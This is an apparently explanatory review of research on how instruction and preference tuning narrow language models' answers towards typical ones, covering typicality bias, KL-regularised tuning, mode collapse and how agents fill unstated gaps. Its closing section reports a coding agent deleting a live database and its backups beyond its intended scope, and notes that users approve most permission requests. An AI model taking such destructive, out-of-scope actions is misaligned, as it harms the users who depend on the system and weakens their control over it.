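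People can sometimes show what they can't describe. If the potter picks out five pages that feel right to her, a model has to work out what they have in common and apply it to a new page. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability *in-context steerability*, defined more precisely as a model's ability to let information in the prompt override its prior expectations.

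Examples in a prompt can also simply identify a task the model can already do. Three English sentences with French translations, for instance, show that the task is translation. But a person's past choices give the model information it could not have had before, such as whether this potter likes large photographs.

The more strongly a model expects a typical user, the more evidence it needs before it predicts an unusual one. Suppose, as in the earlier example with ten website choices, that 80 per cent of users belong to a majority and 20 per cent to a minority, and that each choice the model sees is nine times as likely to be made by a minority user as by a majority user. The odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the majority. After one such choice they are 4 to 9, so the model should now expect a minority user. If the model instead starts with odds of 999 to 1, one choice only brings them down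 to 111 to 1. After three choices the majority is still slightly ahead, and it takes a fourth to change the prediction.

Sorensen and colleagues compared the base versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In one task, the model gets a person's answers to some questions from the World Values Survey and has to predict their answers to others. Many of the tasks similarly concern individuals, but some involve other kinds of variation, such as numbers drawn from an unknown distribution.

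The table compares the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models with that of their base models. It also includes eight ordinary ability tests, where examples only help a model use what it already knows.

| | Comparisons | Significantly worse after tuning | No significant change | Significantly better after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks that need steering** | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| **Ordinary ability tests** | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

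The published counts in each row add up to one fewer than the total. Two of the seven improvements were on predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for. Prompt format is unlikely to explain the losses, because Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats with each instruction-tuned model and used the best one.

Tuning reduced accuracy only slightly in some cases. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent and Qwen's from 41.1 to 40.6. Confidence in the right answer changed more. The researchers measured this using *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual answer. Gemma's average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the typical probability fell from about 22 per cent to under 2 per cent. Across all the multiple-choice and similar tasks,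 loss was higher after tuning in every comparison for Gemma and Qwen, and in 11 of 25 for Llama.

An overconfident assistant may not ask the user a question, and a few examples from the user may not be enough to correct it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, though they didn't test this. Their training method, Spectrum Tuning, usually matched the base models and sometimes did better.

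The models in this experiment are small and no longer recent, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the leading assistants. The tasks also measure how well a model predicts a person's answers, not whether it can make something the person likes. An assistant that predicts poorly can still do reasonably well at making something the person likes, especially if the person can comment on a draft. But examples matter most to people who can't put their wishes into words, and these people have no easy way to compensate when a model learns too little from the examples.

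### Varying the goal and the wording together

If two potters give a model equally clear hints, we might expect the one who wants something rare to need more words or examples than the one who wants something common. A brief search found no experiment that tests this by varying both how unusual a goal is and how fully the user states it.

Some existing experiments vary how the user's goal is conveyed or how common it is, but not both. CORE-100 compares implied and stated requirements but doesn't vary how common the user's goal is. *The Riddle Riddle* compares familiar and unfamiliar questions but states both in full. Sorensen and colleagues give models different numbers of examples, but their main results don't separate people with common tastes from people with rare ones.

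HOB comes closest to testing this. In 19 of its scenarios, Li and colleagues varied how strongly the wording favours the usual answer, for instance by placing the car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the wording favoured the usual answer less. HOB also varies how openly the prompt states the requirement, but some of these versions change the question too. In the most explicit car wash version, the user asks how to get the car there, which makes the answer almost obvious.

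To test this directly, researchers could ask many people who send the same request what they want, to learn how common each goal is. They could then give a model the request with each goal implied, stated or shown, and compare its answers with those it gives to the request alone. As in CORE-100, they would also need versions in which the hint points to nothing unusual, to catch models that drop the default after any extra remark.

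## How does preference tuning push models towards typical answers?

Sorensen and colleagues found that small models often became worse at predicting individuals after developers trained them to follow instructions. Preference tuning is part of that training, and its mathematics suggests two reasons why a tuned model might favour typical answers. The judges who compare answers may like familiar text, and the method keeps tendencies the model had before tuning.

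### The objective and its solution

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the gap between two answers' scores determines how often judges prefer the higher-scoring one. The odds of that preference are *e* to the power of the gap, so a gap of 0 means an even split and a gap of 1 means judges prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time.

Developers then adjust the main model to make this quantity as large as possible:

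average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far tuning has moved the model. If *b*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before tuning and *p*(*y*) is its probability afterwards, the divergence is the average of log(*p*(*y*)/*b*(*y*)) over the tuned model's answers. All logarithms here are natural. The setting β determines how heavily the model is penalised for moving. Without this penalty, the model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51 per cent of judges preferred one of two answers, that would then be enough to eliminate the other.

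Developers usually start preference tuning from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis from the base model instead, and the examples below do the same.

The best possible tuned model has a simple formula. For a single request, the objective is the average of *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*b*(*y*)), where *r*(*y*) is the reward. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β times the average of log(*p*(*y*)/(*b*(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)/β))). Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between the tuned model and a distribution proportional to *b*(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)/β). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore largest when

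*p*(*y*) ∝ *b*(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer starts with its base probability, the reward multiplies it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this kind of training as updating a belief, with the base model as the initial belief and the reward as the evidence.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two answers have the same reward, perfect tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. Suppose three websites are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Perfect tuning would keep those probabilities the same. It can make bad answers rarer, but it doesn't make a rare good answer more likely relative to common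 answers that are equally good.

### When judges like familiar text

Zhang's team argues that judges don't treat equally good answers equally, because they prefer text that seems familiar. This is *typicality bias*. Zhang and colleagues represent it by splitting the reward into two parts:

*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log *b*(*y*)

Here *q*(*y*) is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a term that cancels out because it is the same for every answer to a request. If α is 0.2, an answer that is seven times as likely as another under the base model gets a bonus of 0.2 × log 7 = 0.39. Judges who see no difference in quality would then prefer it about 60 per cent of the time.

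Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model multiplies each base probability by *b*(*y*)^(α/β). The result is

*p*(*y*) ∝ *b*(*y*)^γ × *e*^(*q*(*y*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

This γ is unrelated to the one Park and colleagues used to measure concern for inequality. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3, so tuning cubes the base probabilities of equally good answers. For the three websites, the cubes are 0.343, 0.008 and 0.001, which add to 0.352. Dividing each cube by this total gives the last column of the table.

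| | Base model (%) | Tuned, no typicality bias (%) | Tuned, γ = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most typical website** | 70 | 70 | 97.4 |
| **Second website** | 20 | 20 | 2.3 |
| **Third website** | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |

A mild preference among judges has almost eliminated two good answers. The effect resembles lowering the temperature to one third, but it applies to whole answers rather than one token at a time.

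Because the formula applies to whole answers, it can also favour an option that the base model chooses less often, if that option has one standard form and the alternative comes in many. Suppose the base model leaves out the shop 60 per cent of the time, producing six different pages with a probability of 10 per cent each, and produces one standard shop page the other 40 per cent of the time. If all seven pages are equally good, cubing the probabilities gives the shop page 0.064 and the other pages 0.006 in total, so the tuned model builds the shop 91 per cent of the time.

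The base probability of an answer also differs from how often its words appear in text. When Zhang's team repeatedly asked a model to name a US state, it answered "California" 95 per cent of the time, although "New York" appeared more often in a large sample of pretraining text.

### How much better an unusual answer has to be

Suppose a judge who has only the potter's five words considers a page with a shop and a page without one equally good. The quality terms cancel, so the judge prefers the more typical page, which is the one with the shop. Assuming equal quality is favourable to the potter, because the judge may well score the page with the shop higher on quality too.

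Reward models may also give different scores to equally good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. Tuning can greatly amplify such errors. With a β of 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the likelihood of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by about 10^43.

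If the potter does state her goal, her preferred page can earn a higher score for quality. Call this page *u* and the typical page *t*. The tuned model is more likely to produce *u* if

*b*(*u*)^γ × *e*^(*q*(*u*)/β) > *b*(*t*)^γ × *e*^(*q*(*t*)/β)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the margin that her page needs. Since βγ = α + β, the condition becomes

*q*(*u*) − *q*(*t*) > (α + β) × log(*b*(*t*)/*b*(*u*))

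Suppose the base model gives the typical page a probability of 70 per cent and her page 10 per cent. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, her page must be better by more than 0.3 × log 7 = 0.58. Without typicality bias, the margin would be only 0.1 × log 7 = 0.19.

The Bradley–Terry model converts these margins into shares of judges. About 64 per cent of judges would have to prefer her page on quality alone, compared with 55 per cent if there were no typicality bias. The next table shows how the tuned model would choose between the two pages as her message makes her goal clearer to the judges, with the base probabilities kept fixed for simplicity.

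| Judges who would prefer her page on quality alone (%) | Chance that the tuned model chooses her page (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 14 |
| 70 | 93 |
| 80 | 99.97 |

A weak hint barely changes the result, but a slightly stronger one reverses it. If she writes "no online sales", nearly every judge should prefer the page without a shop, and her page should win easily. The phrase also makes a shop less likely under the base model, so her page needs a smaller margin to win. This fits the CORE-100 results, where stating the missing fact solved most of the problem. Typicality bias should matter most when a user's goal is unstated or only hinted at.

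### Do judges really prefer typical text?

Zhang's team bases the idea of typicality bias on several findings from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They also examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. These findings make the bias plausible, but they don't show how strongly it affects people who compare chatbot answers.

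To measure this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated how likely each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then tested whether the likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama and 0.65 using GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the likelihood gap was one standard deviation larger, the odds that raters found the likelier answer more helpful were 42 to 47 per cent higher.

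The result also held across all 28,283 pairs when the researchers adjusted for correctness, although the estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was more likely under the base model in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. These comparisons are weaker evidence because they did not hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets.

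Two answers in the HelpSteer test can be equally correct while one is clearer, more complete or better organised, and that answer may also be more predictable. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from another preference dataset. When only one answer used lists or similar formatting, the annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. If such formatting is also common in training text, a preference for answers that are easy to scan could look like a preference for typical ones.

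Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had the same difficulty separating predictability from quality in short stories. They wanted pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. To get the less predictable stories, they raised the temperature for some and selected naturally unpredictable ones for others. They then read eight pairs without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories. The sample is tiny, and they had chosen four of the pairs for their extreme differences, but the result shows why a judge might have good reasons to prefer predictable text.

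The HelpSteer estimates are therefore good evidence that raters tend to prefer more probable text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Researchers could separate familiarity from usefulness by rewriting the same answer in more and less familiar ways and having independent readers check that the versions are equally useful.

### Why the measured bias doesn't give γ

The estimate of 0.57 has to be divided by the answer's length before it goes into the formula, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and with β = 0.1, γ is only 1.03. Without the division, γ would be 6.7, and the first of the three websites would get almost all of the probability.

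The bias can still have a noticeable effect because long answers can differ enormously in probability. If one answer's log-probability is higher by an average of 0.5 per token, the bias multiplies its odds by about 17. But that answer is already *e*^100 times as likely under the base model, so the bias adds relatively little to its existing lead.

An α measured from one group's ratings also can't be combined with a β from somebody else's training run unless the rewards are on the same scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The value of 3 in the website example illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of γ for any real model.

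### Are model judges biased too?

Models that developers use as judges might learn the same bias. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of stories written by people and by AI. Human raters found little difference in quality, but a model judge systematically favoured the AI-written stories, even though it had no information about who wrote them. Their familiar style may explain this preference, but so could some other feature of AI writing.

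If preference tuning also made models favor predictable text when judging writing, the bias could grow from one generation of models to the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. A version from each stage of training wrote stories and compared pairs of stories by the other family. The stories became more predictable with training, but the judges' preferences hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. Statistical uncertainty allows for an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

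Zhang's team argues that human raters already prefer typical text. Among the 2026 studies, Nik Khah and Bahreini's comes closest to a rebuttal, but it tests a different claim, that training strengthens this preference in model judges. Their result is evidence against a rapidly growing feedback loop, at least in small models that judge stories. It doesn't show that human preference data is free of the bias.

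### When the judges are unbiased

If α is zero, typicality bias disappears from the formula, but the base probabilities remain. Xiao's team showed in 2024 that these probabilities can distort the result of tuning even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which the team calls *preference collapse*, the tuned model almost completely ignores a minority preference.

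The formula multiplies the base model's odds by the reward's odds. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges and β is 1. If the base model favours neither, the tuned model also chooses apples 70 per cent of the time. But if the base model chooses apples 80 per cent of the time, the tuned odds are 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, so the tuned model chooses apples about 90 per cent of the time. Tuning therefore counts the popularity of apples twice, once from the base model and once from the judges.

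The base model's probabilities can also outweigh the preference of most judges. In the next table, 70 per cent of judges prefer the less typical of two answers, and the reward model represents this exactly. The figures show how often the tuned model gives that less typical answer.

| Base model's odds in favour of the typical answer | Judges' favourite, β = 1 (%) | Judges' favourite, β = 0.1 (%) |
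|---|---|---|
| **4 to 1** | 37 | 99.9 |
| **99 to 1** | 2.3 | 98 |
| **1,000,000 to 1** | 0.0002 | 0.5 |

When β is high, the base model's preference usually wins. When β is low, the judges' majority usually wins, unless the base model's preference is extreme. Neither setting reproduces the 70–30 split.

Xiao and colleagues looked for extreme preferences in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by generating two answers to each prompt. The starting models often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Collapse could therefore happen in practice, but the imbalance may have little to do with typical goals. The researchers suggest that length could be the cause, because each extra token usually makes an answer less probable. A short page and a long page can therefore have very different probabilities even if both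 include a shop.

### Amplifying the majority

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper shows that tuning raises the judges' preference odds to the power 1/β. If 80 per cent of judges prefer one answer and the base model favours neither, a β of 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1, so the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

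This kind of collapse is sometimes reasonable, because always guessing the more likely preference can satisfy the most people. Slocum's team also notes that amplifying the majority can filter out random errors by raters, who disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the dataset used for its experiments. But this only works if most raters prefer what most users prefer. When a tuned model gives the same answer almost every time, tools such as ClarifyGPT also have no disagreement to detect.

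Researchers disagree about why preference tuning reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the KL penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty counteracts it. The two views are easier to reconcile if the penalty is split, as Slocum's team does, into a part that rewards variety and a part that rewards answers to which the base model assigns high probability. Removing the whole penalty would make the collapse worse, because the model would then always give the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority was only 51 per cent. Keeping it preserves some variety but pulls the model towards the base model's likely answers instead of the real spread of opinion.

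### Why the distinction matters

The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in training. Better judges could reduce typicality bias, but even perfect judgments would leave the base model's influence in place. Lowering β weakens that influence but does not remove the judges' bias. The potter's threshold, (α + β) × log(*b*(*t*)/*b*(*u*)), is still about α × log(*b*(*t*)/*b*(*u*)) when β is near zero. A lower β also makes γ larger, so the model favours the typical answer more strongly when two answers are equally good.

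The base model can affect the reward as well as the penalty, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values, and traced the differences to the probabilities assigned by the underlying models. Differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. A reward model could therefore carry over some preferences from its pretrained model even if human judges had no typicality bias.

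Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that both of these mechanisms persist however much preference data developers collect. More of the same data helps training get closer to its target, but here the target itself favours typical answers.

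## How much of the effect comes from other stages of training?

Even if developers removed typicality bias from their preference data, the base model's probabilities would still favour some answers over others. Other stages of training can also narrow a model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate a particular set of examples, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already succeeds. Some needs may also be missing from the pretraining text.

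Researchers can find out at which stage a model's answers lose variety by testing copies of the model saved after each stage. These tests measure how much the answers narrow, but not whether they narrow towards typical ones.

### Three ways to train one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. All have about 7 billion parameters and share one base model, but they follow three different training paths.

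The Think models reason at length before they answer. During supervised fine-tuning, they imitated about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both the Think and Instruct models then went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

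Each model answered every request 16 times, across 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. The main measure of variety turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs of answers. The table shows the average change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
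|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Think** | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| **Instruct** | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| **RL-Zero** | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety came at supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line. Even so, the Instruct models lost more at fine-tuning on average, although Karouzos and colleagues describe them as collapsing at preference tuning. Preference tuning removed the larger share on only six of the 15 tasks, including summarising news and solving algebra problems. On the four tasks most like the potter's request, which involve open-ended instructions, stories and conversations, fine-tuning removed 47 to 65 per cent of the Instruct line's variety and preference tuning removed 2 to 15 per cent.

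Another measure, the estimated number of meaningfully different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording did not converge in the same way. The Think models' stories became much more varied in phrasing while their content became more alike, so a user who compares two drafts may find the same idea in different sentences.

Some of this loss is welcome, because a base model often gets things wrong in many different ways and may not answer the request at all. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss due to removing errors from the loss due to narrowing the range of correct answers. Narrowing accounted for less than a tenth of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Stories and websites can't be checked this way, and an unusual answer may be exactly what somebody wanted.

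### Learning from one or two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's early loss of variety to its training examples. Two teacher models with similar training produce a narrow range of answers, and the student model learns to reproduce that range. If both teachers put a shop on almost every studio website, the student's training data will contain very few studio sites without one, whatever human designers would have done. Preference tuning then has little variety left to remove.

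The comparison supports this account but doesn't prove it, because the two lines differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct line also started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, and its fine-tuning restored a median of 40 per cent of what was lost. The Instruct line's 38 per cent loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, and doesn't show what broader examples would do to a base model.

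The Think models might instead have narrowed because they reason before answering. The researchers tested this by making them answer without reasoning, and concluded that variety did not recover. Their published scores support this for most tasks, but there are clear exceptions in summarisation. On summaries of online posts, turning off reasoning doubled the final Think model's variety score from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the recovered variety may be mistakes.

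Even if the teachers' examples caused the loss of variety, preference tuning could still be responsible. The teachers were finished models whose developers had already trained them to give good answers. If judges' preference for familiar text shaped a teacher's answers, training on those answers can make a student favor familiar text before its own preference tuning begins. The table shows when variety disappeared, but the cause may lie in the training of an earlier model. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on human answers and another on a tuned model's answers to the same requests.

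### Evidence that preference tuning does more

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the collapse to preference tuning. Liu tested two other families of models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times, and a program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. The number of groups ranges from one, when the answers are nearly the same, to ten, when they all differ.

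| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr: average groups** | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| **Zephyr: questions with one group (%)** | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| **Tulu 3: average groups** | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |
| **Tulu 3: questions with one group (%)** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Liu's conclusion rests mainly on the rise from 1.5 to 4 per cent in Zephyr, or from three questions to eight. The average number of groups fell by about the same amount at fine-tuning as at preference tuning. In Tulu 3, variety partly recovered after fine-tuning, though the last column for that model also includes some reinforcement learning. Liu's stronger evidence is the average next-token uncertainty in Zephyr, which fell by 0.12 at fine-tuning and 0.28 at preference tuning.

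The collapse was much larger in Qwen3-14B, where the share of questions with only one group of answers rose from 1 per cent in the base model to 28.5 per cent in the finished one. Its developers haven't published the version between the two stages, so nobody can say which stage caused it.

The choice of questions explains part of the disagreement. On TruthfulQA, the Instruct line studied by Karouzos and colleagues lost only 8 per cent of its variety at fine-tuning and 48 per cent at preference tuning, much as Liu's account predicts. The Think line lost 66 per cent at fine-tuning on the same questions, so the training examples matter too. The studies also measure variety differently. Liu compared letters, so a model that rephrases one idea ten times can look varied.

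Preference tuning can also remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), tuning a version of Llama 3.1 that had already learned to follow instructions did not collapse the number of functionally different answers, and sometimes raised it. Together, these results make it unlikely that typicality bias in a model's own preference data explains most of the narrowing in every model, but they don't show what share it explains in models generally.

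### When equally good answers compete for reward

Reinforcement learning can favour a common answer even if the scoring is perfectly fair. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this from how the probabilities change when training maximises average reward. For two outcomes *i* and *j* with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ,

rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

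Here *a* is an outcome's *advantage*, its reward minus the model's current average reward. The advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability because the model learns more from outcomes it tries more often.

Suppose a checker gives 1 to working pages and 0 to broken ones. The model builds a working page with a shop 50 per cent of the time, a working page without one 30 per cent of the time, and a broken page 20 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so both working pages have an advantage of 0.2. The push towards each page is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the page with a shop and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the page without one. Training therefore increases the lead of the page with a shop, even though both working pages get the same reward.

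If no page were ever broken, both advantages would be zero and nothing would change. The drift slows as broken pages become rare. When they have fallen to 1 per cent, the equation gives about 78 per cent of pages with a shop and 21 per cent without. The ratio between the two has then grown from 1.7 to 1 to nearly 4 to 1, which is far from collapse, though in theory it keeps growing slowly.

The Olmo 3 experiments suggest that the size of this effect varies widely. The RL-Zero models were trained for reward with no penalty for moving away from the base model, and they kept 93 per cent of their variety. They also learned fairly little, getting between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems right on their first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model. The Instruct line's reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety on the same problems,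 as one would expect if the most common correct method were crowding out the others.

### Too few examples

A model may also misjudge how varied its answers should be because it has seen too few examples. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent answers match. If 80 per cent of people want their website to be a shop, two people chosen at random agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If a model builds a shop 95 per cent of the time, two of its websites match 90.5 per cent of the time. Dividing 90.5 by 68 gives a ratio of 1.33, and a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are not varied enough. A model that builds a shop half of the time has a ratio of 0.74, so its answers are too varied.

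Random error in small samples reduces variety on average. Suppose half of all training runs learn a rate of 60 per cent and the other half learn a rate of 100 per cent. The average rate is still 80 per cent, but the average chance that two answers match is 76 per cent (halfway between 52 and 100), compared with 68 per cent if every run had learned a rate of 80 per cent.

The model's starting point can outweigh this error. If a model begins with nearly even odds and sees few examples, its odds stay too close to even and its answers are too varied. A model that begins with strong favourites may stay too narrow if those favourites are also common in the examples.

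Skobelev and colleagues tested this with two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes. The models started from random settings in one language and with a preference for a few tokens in the other. The experiments produced both mode collapse and excess spread.

The researchers then fine-tuned four existing language models on people's answers to three large surveys. In three of the four, matches were at first 1.6 to 2.9 times as common as among the real respondents. With enough training examples, the ratio came close to 1 in all four models. On solutions to programming problems, some models started above the human level and others below it, and they moved towards it.

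These results are compatible with the idea that models fine-tuned on examples from a narrow source give less varied answers. More fine-tuning data brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of whoever wrote the examples. This restores variety if thousands of people wrote them, but if two models did, the fine-tuned model imitates those two more closely.

### Needs that nobody wrote down

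All the causes so far concern how training changes the odds of answers the base model could already give. Breaux and Singhal argue that pretraining text may also omit some needs altogether, because people never speak or write them down. Models answer questions more accurately when their training data contains more documents on the subject, so Breaux and Singhal infer that accuracy on tasks that depend on tacit knowledge is "likely to be poor". They add that models make more things up when a subject is thinly covered, and that people tend to trust text that is easy to read whether or not it is right.

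If this is correct, better judges would not help much. Preference tuning multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an option whose probability starts near zero will usually stay unlikely unless the user mentions it.

The argument is still mostly conjecture. Experiments support the link between documents and accuracy, but they concern factual questions with recorded answers. A need is different because a model might infer it from related material, such as complaints, reviews or an outsider's description of a town. The claim that unspoken needs are missing from the data is plausible but hard to check, since nobody can search text for what people didn't write. The same review cites a study in which language models suggested useful features for new kinds of apps, so models can evidently propose things that a particular customer never asked for, though a useful idea for an app is easier to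 find than a small community's unspoken rules.

Researchers who watch people work, as Sporsem and colleagues did in the maritime industry, could test the conjecture by listing the needs that emerged only from watching and those that people readily stated in interviews. If models proposed far fewer of the needs that emerged only from watching, that would directly support the conjecture.

The potter's sense of what would seem pushy to people in her town is a better example of missing text than her wish to have no shop, because plenty of studios have websites that sell nothing.

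### What each cause would predict

The causes should produce different defaults, so a default can give some indication of where it came from.

| Cause | Default to expect |
|---|---|
| **Typicality bias** | An answer that the base model already rates as likely and that judges find familiar |
| **Narrow teachers** | The teachers' own habits, even if they are rare in human writing |
| **Maximising average reward** | The acceptable answer that was most common when this stage began |
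| **Too few examples** | Different defaults in different training runs, fading as examples are added |
| **Missing text** | Answers that overlook the need on every attempt until the user mentions it |

Models from different developers share some defaults, such as the near-unanimous "oak" in Parikh's census. Accidents of sampling should differ between developers, so common sources of text, shared teachers or similar judges are more likely explanations.

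Stories provide a default that is hard to trace to ordinary text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts such as "Write a story". About half contained a lighthouse and a quarter a character called Elias. The name was roughly 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels, and it was also rare in the web text used to train Olmo 3. The names models favour also differ from those people commonly give their children. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), the most common names in English stories by 19 models were Elara, Tiber and Leo, while the most common in the American birth register used for comparison were Jacob, Michael and Ethan.

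Later training is a more likely source of the pattern. Hamilton and Mimno chose 11 words that are typical of the generated stories, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", and searched for them in the stories in Olmo 3's later training data. At least one appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent of those used for preference tuning and 10.9 per cent of those used for reinforcement learning. These shares are far below the 88 per cent in the generated stories, so training must have amplified the pattern. The base model might also favour Elias in reply to this particular prompt, even though the name is rare elsewhere, but the study didn't test that. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, and that a lighthouse keeper is a safe choice.

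## What happens when an agent fills the gaps and acts?

An *agent* is a model connected to tools such as a command line and a file editor. A program runs each command the model proposes and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next one. If the potter gives her request to an agent, it may install software, set up a product database and put the site online before she sees any of it. She could ignore a shopping cart in a draft, but on a live site customers might already be using it to order bowls she doesn't want to ship.

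Some effects are much harder to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which provided a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but the instruction didn't restrict it to that copy. It deleted the live database and its backups.

Many agents can ask permission before they run a command, but people rarely say no. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are presumably harmless, so users can easily approve a harmful one out of habit.

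### The usual tools and the usual look

An agent that starts a project from scratch has to make many technical choices that the user may not know exist. Ong points out in *How AI coding agents choose your stack* that an agent asked for a starter app picks a framework, a database, a login system and a hosting service, which shape the whole project. If the potter's agent decides to include a shop, it also has to add a payment service, a way to store orders and probably customer accounts.

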